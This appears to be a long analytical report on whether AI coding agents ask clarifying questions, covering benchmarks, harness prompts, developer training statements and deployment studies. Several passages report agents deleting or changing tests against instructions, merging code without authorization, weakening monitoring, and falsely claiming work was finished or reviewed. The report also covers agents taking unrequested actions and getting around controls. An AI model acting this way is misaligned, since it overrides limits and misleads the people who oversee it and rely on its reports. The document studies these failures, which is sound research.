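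Two models also attempted the tasks under two other conditions, one with no client and one with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% with no client, 49% after an interview and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Both models are therefore fairly good at asking useful questions when told to, but they complete much less after an interview than with full information. Some of the loss occurs after the client has answered. Depending on the model, 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed still received wrong answers in the second run.

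Across the nine models, those that completed more of the software also tended to understand the client better, with a correlation of 0.89. Nine models are stronger evidence than four, and the result fits the finding that being better at working alone doesn't make a model worse at asking. But every agent was instructed to ask, so the correlation doesn't show whether better coders are more or less inclined to ask, and a model that never asks unprompted could score very well on SWE-Clar.

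### When colleagues hold the answers

In a company, the missing information is often spread among several people, and part of the job is finding the right person to ask. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents on 101 programming assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent gets a brief handoff and has to gather the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the test, the requirements for an assignment are spread over six colleagues on average. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code.

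GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. But these two models passed about 63% of the tests for new features, so they did much of the work in a typical assignment without finishing it.

A control run suggests that these low completion rates had causes other than a failure to ask. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests for new features but completed exactly as many assignments as before. Missing information had reduced their partial progress, but other failures were enough to keep them from finishing.

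Opus 5.5 sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it often failed to follow up. Cornelißen reports that it never returned to the question in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. An ordinary ask rate would count these cases as successes because the agent did ask. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% involved a requirement that Opus already had but hadn't implemented correctly.

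DeepSeek V4 Pro was much closer to the silent agent that the coupling claim describes. It sent almost no messages to colleagues and learned only about 2% of the requirements they knew. As on HiL-Bench, models from different companies behaved very differently.

The agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests. Asking more questions wouldn't have helped, because the instruction was already clear. Training an agent to clarify its task may therefore do little to stop it from overstepping.

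Outside coding, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays with 15 colleagues, a company handbook and nine business systems. The agent handles routine duties while running a project across several departments, and only colleagues can complete some of the project's steps. A workday counts as solved only if the agent fulfills every duty without taking a prohibited action, such as an unauthorized shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

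These results don't measure asking alone either, since an agent that consulted colleagues perfectly could still fail by missing a deadline or forgetting a duty. But they show that the best models of late 2026 can complete long office tasks that depend on other people, which an agent unwilling to contact anyone could not do. They also show that developers can now measure such work automatically, so cost is becoming a weaker reason to leave people out of tests.

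### How the simulated user affects the results

The simulated users in these tests are generally more helpful than real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be too cooperative. It could also supply file locations that many people reporting a bug wouldn't know. In SWE-Clar, a supervisor model checks each of the simulated client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. Such users raise *q*, the chance of success after an answer. Most of the tests also don't penalize the agent for taking up the user's time, so *c* is close to zero. An agent that asks sparingly because real people dislike interruptions will look worse in these tests than it would in a product.

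Real clients also don't reveal everything at once. Li, Wang and colleagues found that in the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came out later. A SWE-Clar agent has to get all of them before it begins, which makes its job harder than the freelancer's in this respect, though its client is unusually well prepared.

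HiL-Bench's user is unhelpful in a different way. If a question doesn't match a planted blocker, the user replies only that the question is irrelevant, even if it concerns a reasonable choice that the task's creators hadn't thought of. A real user might say that either option is fine. Some questions that would be sensible in practice therefore lower the agent's precision, and the curt reply could make the agent less likely to ask again.

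The test setting may affect whether the agent asks. A tool named `ask_human` strongly hints that someone is available, so a model might ask more often than it would in a product with a less obvious way to reach the user. But a SWE-bench repository in a research harness looks very much like a task with no user, and a model that has learned to work alone in such settings may ask less in the test than in a product. That difference would make the test a poor guide to products, but it would also be a sign that training without a user had shaped the model's behavior. The existing tests can't separate these effects.

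Most of these evaluations also give no credit for stating an assumption, because hidden tests grade the final code and the user never reviews it. King and Flanigan's simulated user is an exception, because it replies to every message. In one task, their agent proposed converting a function's input to a set, a type of collection in Python. The user objected that any input other than a set should raise an error. The agent learned the missing requirement by stating its plan, which served the same purpose as asking a question, but a count of questions could easily miss such an exchange.

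To check how realistic their simulated user was, King and Flanigan had people review 120 conversations. In 97.5% of them, the user stuck to the facts of the issue, pursued its goal and didn't claim to do things it couldn't, such as run code. Without a step in which the model checked and revised its own replies, the figure was 82.5%. These checks show that the user was consistent, but not that a real person would have known the answers or had the patience to give them.

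*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) built simulated users from the recorded sessions of 16 people who work with coding agents, then asked each person to judge the imitation of them. The participants thought that 49% of the replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Five found the imitation wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on a point that they would have dropped. A simulated user who writes long messages and keeps pressing a point gives an agent more information, and more chances to recover from a bad guess, than many real users would.

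The gaps in the information are often artificial too. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with issues that people had written vaguely, and found that the real issues contained more error messages, code and instructions for reproducing the problem. An agent given a real vague issue therefore has more to work with and may have less need to ask.

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection against Dialogue-SWEBench, which deliberately removes details from complete issues. They instead took 163 original requests from 31 code repositories and identified the requirements each left unstated, an average of 4.5 per task. The agents had no user to ask. Three coding agents, each tested with six models, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Failure to recover an unstated requirement was the main problem in 24.5 to 46.0% of runs, depending on the setup.

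Natural gaps matter, but many don't call for a question. In one of these tasks, a user complained that a program removed spaces when importing tab-separated files. The request didn't say that imports of comma-separated files should stay as they were, but a careful programmer would probably assume so. HiL-Bench excludes gaps that an agent could fill with a sensible assumption like this, and *SWE-RPG* has no user to ask about the rest. Neither test can measure how often an agent in ordinary work reaches a gap that only its user can fill.

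## The same model under different product instructions

An agent may ask few questions because of how its product is set up rather than how its model was trained. Developers write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and decide when the agent may use a tool for asking questions. Researchers can test whether these settings account for most of the lack of questions by keeping the model fixed and changing its instructions.

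### Four agents before and after tuning

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on HiL-Bench's incomplete tasks, in harnesses that developers use for real work. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the open-source OpenCode with GLM-5.1. The first three harnesses come with a tool for asking the user questions, and the team added one to OpenCode. With their default instructions, all four agents asked very few questions.

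The team then tried to get the agents to ask as many useful questions as possible. They wrote a skill file, which contains instructions an agent can load for a particular kind of work, explaining when to ask and how to word a useful question, and they repeated the guidance in the system prompt. They also gave the three agents that already had a question tool a second one, modeled on HiL-Bench's `ask_human`. All four agents asked more and solved more tasks, but the gains were very uneven.

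| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved within three attempts, default setup | 7% | 3% |
| Tasks solved with the "MUST ask" wording | 53% | 12% |
| Increase in questions per attempt with that wording | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Tasks solved with the best setup tried | 53% | 15% |

The team's first version of the skill file let an agent skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer. A stricter version required the agent to ask even when the code implied an answer. The change raised Claude Code's success rate by 22%, which must be a relative gain, since its best result was 15%. Claude Code had apparently been skipping questions because it inferred the answers. Codex didn't benefit, because it was already asking about as much as it could under the looser rule.

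The "MUST ask" version kept the strict rule and added warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask." Codex then asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5 in the default setup. HiL-Bench tasks have 3.8 blockers on average, so the default agent couldn't have asked about most of them. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Codex responds strongly to commands. But the increase also includes the effects of the extra tool and the general guidance, which the default setup lacked. If Codex was already near its maximum under the looser rule, the forceful wording may have added fairly little.

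The success rates also exaggerate the difference between the two agents, because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. On tasks with four blockers, an agent that resolves each blocker 70% of the time has about a 56% chance of succeeding in at least one of three independent attempts, while one that resolves each blocker 50% of the time has about an 18% chance. The question counts are better evidence that the agents responded differently.

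These settings might not suit a product. A ban on inferring answers from the code works on HiL-Bench because its designers chose gaps that the code can't fill. In ordinary work, the same ban would make an agent ask about things it could have looked up. Every task in these runs had gaps, so the results don't show how many needless questions the tuned agents would ask a user whose request was complete.

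### Instructed silence and trained dispositions

Codex ran the same model before and after the changes, so the model's weights can't explain the rise from 7% to 53%. The setup must have been much of the reason it rarely asked by default. Restrictions on asking were probably part of this, because Trinh and colleagues found that some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started to implement its solution. The added tool had no such restriction, and the agents used it much more effectively than the built-in ones.

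But some models change little or not at all when their instructions change, so instructions don't fully explain whether a model asks. Qwen 3 Coder never asked in *Ambig-SWE*, even when it was told that asking was critical, and the Gemma models in *AgentHabit* changed only slightly when told to handle missing information differently.

Claude Code's weaker response suggests that Opus 4.7 is more inclined to work things out for itself. But the harness differed as well as the model, and the rest of Claude Code's system prompt may have worked against the added instructions. In runs that all used the same research harness, SWE-agent, GPT models tended to ask early, while Claude models explored more before asking. This difference probably comes from the models, and so from how their developers trained them.

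The harness still affected when the model asked. GPT-5.5 explored more before asking in Codex than in SWE-agent. The agent's behavior therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a run in a single product can't separate their effects.

None of this shows that benchmarks produced these tendencies, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models responded very differently even though the companies compete on much the same public coding tests. Preferring to search before asking isn't clearly a defect, since the answer is often in the files.

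### Asking tools and planning modes

Anthropic built Claude Code's question tool to make asking easier. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them took users longer than it should have. The team first let Claude attach questions to a finished plan, which confused the model because the user's answers might contradict the plan. Next they had Claude write questions in a format that the program could turn into a menu, but Claude often added sentences or dropped options.

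The third attempt was AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows a set of choices and stops the agent until the user picks one. Claude can call it at any time, though Anthropic particularly prompts it to do so in plan mode. In the incentive argument, a menu lowers *c*, the penalty for asking, so more questions are worth asking. Anthropic would have had little reason to try three designs if it only wanted fewer questions.

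Codex also uses its question tool, `request_user_input`, in Plan mode (Mercer, 2026, *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*). Questions are least disruptive at this stage, because the agent hasn't yet built anything on a wrong assumption, but many of HiL-Bench's blockers emerge only later. Trinh and colleagues want agents to mix exploring, planning, asking and implementing, which is hard in a product that allows questions only during planning.

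The rules also change from one release to the next. In Claude Code's auto mode, automatic safety checks replace most requests for permission. According to Matins (2026), a digest of Claude Code updates, this mode could also suppress the AskUserQuestion tool when the user's instructions called for that tool, until version 2.1.146 was released on 21 May 2026.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests that developers of long-running agents add a tool for messaging the user mid-task, but warns that Fable 5 rarely calls this tool unless the system prompt also tells it to. Trinh and colleagues found the same pattern with questions, although this tool only sends messages and doesn't collect answers.

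### A chat prompt that favors trying first

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with a new system prompt for its chat apps. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) compared it with the previous model's prompt and found a new section on acting versus clarifying. In that section, Anthropic tells the model that when a request leaves out minor details, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now" rather than an interview. The model should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information, for example when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. It should also try its tools before asking, and finish what it starts.

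These instructions govern Claude.ai and the mobile apps, not Claude Code. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its chat apps but not the one for Claude Code. The difference between the products matters because a poor first answer in a chat usually wastes a minute of the user's reading time, while a coding agent may change dozens of files before anyone looks.

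The new section is also slight evidence that training had not left Opus 4.7 unwilling to ask. Anthropic would have had less reason to discourage interviews if the model never conducted them. But Anthropic may have added the section as a precaution, or to keep the new model's behavior close to the old one's.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompts in English, shows that Anthropic had removed the section from the same model's prompt by 30 October. The shorter prompt still includes the instruction to try to address an ambiguous query before asking about it. It also has a new instruction to ask for a child's age and weight if someone asks about a medicine for the child and gives neither. A wrong guess about a dose can do lasting harm, so this exception fits the incentive argument.

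Anthropic thus changed its instructions about asking in both directions without releasing a new model. It published no ask rates with the changes, so the size of any effect is unknown. The removal may also have changed less than it seems to, because Willison found that the app also gives Claude unpublished instructions about tools and features. In April, the tools included `ask_user_input_v0`, whose description could contain separate advice about when to ask.

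### A reported instruction in Claude Code

In July 2026, a Claude Code user, Milco, reported a much stronger instruction in *Proceed Without Asking*. Milco was frustrated that the agent was starting work nobody had approved and looked into the reason, and the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt. According to the paragraph, the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer questions during the task, and the model should go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the request but stop before destructive actions and real changes of scope. Milco was in fact available and had the product in manual mode.

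A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but Milco also found the text in two places in the installed program. That is good evidence that the text exists, but not that Claude Code normally uses it. On a work account, the agent denied having the instruction. Milco suspects that Claude Code adds the paragraph only under certain settings, or that Anthropic was testing it on some users.

Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 includes a nearly identical paragraph for autonomous pipelines, where it would usually be true that nobody can answer. The guide doesn't mention adding the paragraph to ordinary Claude Code sessions, so that claim relies on Milco's account.

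If the account is accurate, the false statement that the user is absent may matter more than the advice to proceed. If a model has learned to ask only when someone can answer, that statement would bring out the behavior it learned in solo training, even when the user is present.

Anthropic recommends the paragraph because Fable 5 sometimes stops late in a long session to ask for permission it doesn't need. In the same guide, Anthropic warns that Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. A model can both interrupt too often and overstep, and an average ask rate would hide both problems.

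### What users object to

The common-cause claim attributes agents' silence to customers, and there is direct evidence that some questions annoy them. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that users really dislike it when Claude Code finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue. The user has already requested all five parts, so the answer is almost useless. Users could dislike that question and still want the agent to ask about a missing requirement.

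Requests for permission create a similar burden. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 720 reached outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can act freely. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) likewise justifies auto mode by saying that routine actions run without interruptions.

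OpenAI presents its figures as illustrative, but they suggest why developers want to remove such interruptions. If a person would have approved about 99% of the requests anyway, asking for approval usually achieves very little. The figures don't measure how long each interruption takes. An automatic reviewer also can't replace a clarifying question, because it can assess whether an action is safe but not whether the scikit-learn developers wanted a setting to work or be removed.

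How long a clarifying question delays the work depends heavily on whether the user is present. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code describes users who watch, redirect the agent or step away entirely. A question takes a user at the screen a few seconds to answer. If the user has left, it can stop the work for hours, as Tsukuboshi (2026) notes in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*.

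A wrong guess also does more damage when nobody is watching. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a user at the screen can interrupt a mistaken agent at any point, but an absent user may return to hours of work built on the mistake. With the probabilities from the earlier example (*p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9), asking is better than trying first when *c* is below 0.7*d* − 0.03, where *c* is the penalty for the delay caused by asking and *d* is the penalty for having to correct a failed guess. If *d* is 0.5, asking is better whenever *c* is below 0.32, so it can be the right choice even when the user is away.

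On 1 July 2026, Anthropic tried a compromise by releasing a version of Claude Code that continued without the user if a question went unanswered for 60 seconds, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*. A GitHub thread about the change drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Anthropic then made waiting the default again and the timer optional, according to its release notes of 3 July.

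Competing products have had similar timers. Codex's question tool has an optional field that lets the program move on after a set interval, and Mercer identifies this field as the cause of a 60-second countdown. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of the coding editor Cursor reports that its question tool also timed out, in one case after the user had selected an answer but before submitting it. The agent then received a message that the user had skipped the questions and that it should continue with what it knew.

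Several companies added the same feature, which fits the common-cause claim because they all have users who walk away from long jobs. The companies may also have copied one another. Judging by the protest, many users want the agent to keep working but also want the final say when it has asked them something. People who comment on a GitHub thread aren't a representative sample, and neither are the Anthropic employees who try new features first.

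The reversal took two days and required no change to the public benchmarks or the model. This is a small example of what the common-cause and decoupling claims predict when customers want more check-ins. However, it concerned only how long the agent waits after asking, not how readily it asks. A timer can take the decision away from the user without changing the ask rate.

Developers also leave part of the choice to customers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers two opposite instructions for the same models. One tells the model to infer the most useful action and proceed when the user's intent is unclear. The other tells it to stick to research and recommendations until the user explicitly requests changes. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests having Claude interview the user before work begins, starting with questions whose answers would change the architecture.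 These differences make it hard to treat "what users want" as a single cause with a single effect on whether agents ask.

### How tests shape the instructions

Even where a product's instructions explain why an agent doesn't ask questions, benchmarks may have influenced those instructions. In the interview with Willison, Wu said the Claude Code team starts checking changes to the system prompt with trusted outside evaluations and a larger set of its own, and mainly optimizes for capability. The agent gets a complete definition of the task and the full code, and the team checks whether it makes the right decisions, fixes the bugs and passes the tests.

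Tuning a prompt this way could unintentionally select against asking, just as choosing between models by their scores could. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. That result suggests coding skill held up, but if the tasks were fully specified, it doesn't show whether the agent became more or less likely to ask.

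Wu said the team starts with capability because that is most directly what users want. If so, customer demand is the reason for the tests, as the common-cause claim holds, but the tests could still have side effects that no customer requested. Customers can want agents that complete well-defined tasks without wanting agents that guess when a task is poorly defined, and tests made up only of complete tasks don't measure that difference.

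The team also builds tests of behavior from user complaints, which should correct some of these side effects. But complaints probably underreport the questions that an agent should have asked. An unnecessary question annoys users at once and they know exactly what to complain about, but nothing in the conversation shows them that a question was missing. They may discover the agent's wrong assumption days later and report it as a bug in the code, or never discover it.

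## What developers report about training and live use

User complaints are a poor record of the questions an agent failed to ask. But developers also know how they trained their models, and they can count how often agents ask questions in real sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some information about both, and outside researchers have begun to check what coding agents do in real projects.

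### How Anthropic trains Claude to pause

The decoupling claim relies heavily on Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. On a page about trustworthy agents, Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous training scenarios and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. It also trains with Claude's constitution, a document describing how it wants Claude to behave, in which it favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

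Anthropic wants Claude to distinguish gaps it can fill by research from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. In its example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the employer's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit and might ask whether to get the expense policy from a shared drive. It could find the limit by itself, so it needs the user's permission to look, rather than the limit itself. HiL-Bench's blockers, by contrast, are all missing or conflicting information.

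Training that directly rewards pausing raised ask rates in small models. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many of these scenarios it uses, whether a simulated user answers the questions, or whether the scenarios come before or after training on tasks without a user. If they come before, the later training could weaken the habit of asking. If every scenario is ambiguous, the model gets no practice at continuing when a request is clear. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that stops to ask every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

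### OpenAI's rules for when to pause

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version required an agent to work within a scope of autonomy that it shared with the user. The scope covered which sub-goals the agent could pursue, how much money, time or access it could use, and when it had to pause for clarification or approval. If the agent couldn't finish the task within that scope, it had to ask before going further, even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest.

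In the examples, the right behavior depends on the task. Before booking a business trip to London, the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks the user to correct them. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, it suggests archiving them instead so the user can recover them. But when a user has switched on automatic code changes and asks for a fix to a memory leak, the model fixes it without asking.

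In the same document, OpenAI told the model to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and to assume that users have ordinary preferences. It worried that constant requests for confirmation would teach people to approve everything automatically. If the user's intent was unclear, the model could make a safe guess and state its assumptions, but an agent was supposed to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low, which is close to the value-of-information rule.

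On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a version of its Model Spec reorganized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, the model should still seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection.

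Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article on the update, describes an example from the new version in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Suppose 99% of such changes are genuine, the user would catch every fraudulent one, and asking carries the usual penalty of 0.05. By the earlier formula for harmful mistakes, the agent should ask if a misdirected payment does more than four times as much harm as a correct payment does good. A stolen payment could easily do that much harm, so asking makes sense even though paying without asking would nearly always be right.

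OpenAI moved its rule on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which users and developers can explicitly override. This gives customers more control over how cautious the agent is. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

In both the October 2025 and October 2026 versions, OpenAI tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test. It explained in the earlier version that behavior should be consistent across training, evaluation and deployment. In terms of the incentive argument, the company wants *k*, the spillover between settings, to be high for side effects, which makes safety tests more informative. But if the same consistency extended to questions, a model that had learned not to ask when working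 alone would also ask less when it had a user. The strongest form of the decoupling claim instead requires a model that adjusts its behavior to whether somebody can answer.

In explaining its approach to the Spec, OpenAI also writes that it expects agents to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This gives some support to the common-cause claim, because it makes acting on minor assumptions a design goal rather than an accident of the benchmarks.

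The Spec is a statement of aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version and says it is testing new training methods to teach its values. The October 2025 version included nearly the same admission.

### What system cards measure

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and professional computer environments and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including making unauthorized transactions, causing data loss and getting around controls. OpenAI reports this finding in the model's system card, a document describing tests of the model's abilities and risks, and in its safety overview of the model.

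GPT-6 Astra also completed the most tasks on SWE-Clar, so a highly skilled model overstepped less than an earlier one. This is evidence that agents can improve without acting unilaterally more often. GPT-6 Astra may not ask more questions, though, since an agent can also avoid an unauthorized transaction by declining or by finding another way to do the job.

Anthropic's agentic safety results mostly measure how models handle attacks and misuse. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models resist malicious attacks about as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, and helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate. Neither result shows whether an agent will guess at a missing requirement, because a model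 can be good or bad at refusing malicious requests regardless of whether it asks good questions about ordinary work.

The alignment assessments are more relevant here because they cover a model's own unwanted behavior. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

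Comparing releases can't show whether particular training environments caused unilateral action, because developers change much else between releases. But Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, and largely blamed harmlessness training that included almost no tool use. That gap in safety training could explain the actions even if solo tasks hadn't taught the model to overstep, although they might have done so as well.

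### Questions in half a million sessions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, has the most detailed figures on how often a deployed agent asks. Anthropic had Claude analyze 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and rate how complex each user's goal was. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and as tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than their interruptions.

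Claude asks more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. On its page about trustworthy agents, Anthropic goes further and says the pattern gives a sense of the impact of its training. But complex tasks also leave out more information, so a higher ask rate doesn't necessarily mean Claude handles those gaps well.

Suppose 10% of simple tasks lack information that only the user can provide, and the agent asks for it in half of those cases. It then asks on 5% of simple tasks. If half of complex tasks lack such information and the agent asks for it in only a fifth of those cases, it asks on 10% of complex tasks. The agent asks twice as often on complex tasks, but it fails to ask in 80% of the cases where information is missing, compared with 50% on simple tasks.

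Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped and why users interrupted it, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
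| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were for missing details in the request, the problem that *Ambig-SWE* tests. Nearly three times as many offered the user a choice between approaches. Such a choice can matter a great deal, as it would in the scikit-learn case. But an agent can also offer two designs that the user likes equally well and then guess at a requirement the user cares about, and a count of all stops would still make that agent look careful.

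The largest group of interruptions, in which users supply context or corrections, may include some cases where Claude should have asked a question. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, so if 32% of their interruptions are of this kind, they occur in roughly 3% of turns. In some of these turns the user volunteered a fact that Claude could have asked for, while in others the user corrected a mistake that no question would have prevented. The estimate also leaves out wrong assumptions that the user didn't notice in time.

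Anthropic cautions about badly timed questions and also notes that Plan Mode may affect the results. If people use Plan Mode more for complex tasks, and it prompts Claude to ask about the plan, those tasks will have more questions even if Claude's own inclination to ask stays the same.

The study also measured the length of Claude's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic thinks it may reflect growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. If a new model had been much less willing to ask than the one before it, the longest turns might have jumped when it was released. The smooth growth is only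 weak evidence against a sudden drop in asking, because turn length depends on many other things, including how fast the model works.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate isn't directly comparable with how long the model runs in practice, because it measures the difficulty of the task. METR's test also had no human interaction and no real consequences. Still, Claude Code evidently kept consulting users despite the model's good results in a solo test, contrary to what a very strong version of the coupling claim might predict.

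### Who decides what

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at decisions instead of questions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

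On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is a sensible division of labor, and users still seem to be directing the project. But Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions. In the scikit-learn case, whether to make `copy` work or remove it would be a planning decision, and an agent that chose without asking would have been guessing what the developers wanted.

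The study doesn't show how many of Claude's planning decisions were guesses of this kind, and users may have been happy to leave many of them to Claude. Decisions that users specified at the start and decisions they made in reply to a question presumably both count as the user's, so the 70% could come from an agent that asks well or from users who give thorough instructions.

Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude may have acted unilaterally in some of those longer turns, but the same pattern would appear if users explicitly told it to choose the design and build it.

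Claude also does more per prompt for experts, typically taking about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. Experts give more precise directions, so their requests probably have fewer gaps and Claude can do more without asking. A low ask rate among experts could therefore be appropriate. Experts are also more likely to know the answer when Claude does ask, which makes each question more valuable.

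Much of the difference between novices and experts disappears when Anthropic adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. The adjusted increase is 9% per level of expertise, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, whereas the raw figures differ by a factor of 2.4. Comparing ask rates between groups of users could be just as misleading without similar adjustments.

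### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Independent evidence of unilateral action comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Somewhat more than half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from agents used inside Transluce, the research organization that published the study. A language model used a detailed rubric to judge each session for monitor evasion and overselling. Monitor evasion means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Overselling means making overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring unfinished work complete.

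Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% had a severe case of monitor evasion and 1.8% had a severe case of overselling. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences. Some agents merged changes into a project's main branch without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. One deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. If it had disclosed the deletion, the user could have decided what to do about it.

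The rates in Transluce's own sessions were far lower, at 0.0% for monitor evasion and 0.1% for overselling. At the SWE-chat rate, Transluce's 3,671 sessions would have included about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion, but they included at most one. The users, projects, instructions or choice of models must therefore make a large difference. The study can't show which, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

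The rubrics cover only misconduct, so these rates don't measure how often agents should have asked. They would leave out an agent that honestly misread a vague request and built the wrong feature. Overselling can hide unilateral action, but it isn't unilateral action in itself.

Rewarding an agent for passing checks could plausibly encourage it to weaken them, but only if it can alter the checks that determine its reward. On SWE-bench, the tests that determine the score are hidden from the agent, so disabling the visible ones doesn't directly raise its score. The unauthorized changes Zhang found are therefore weak evidence about SWE-bench-style training in particular.

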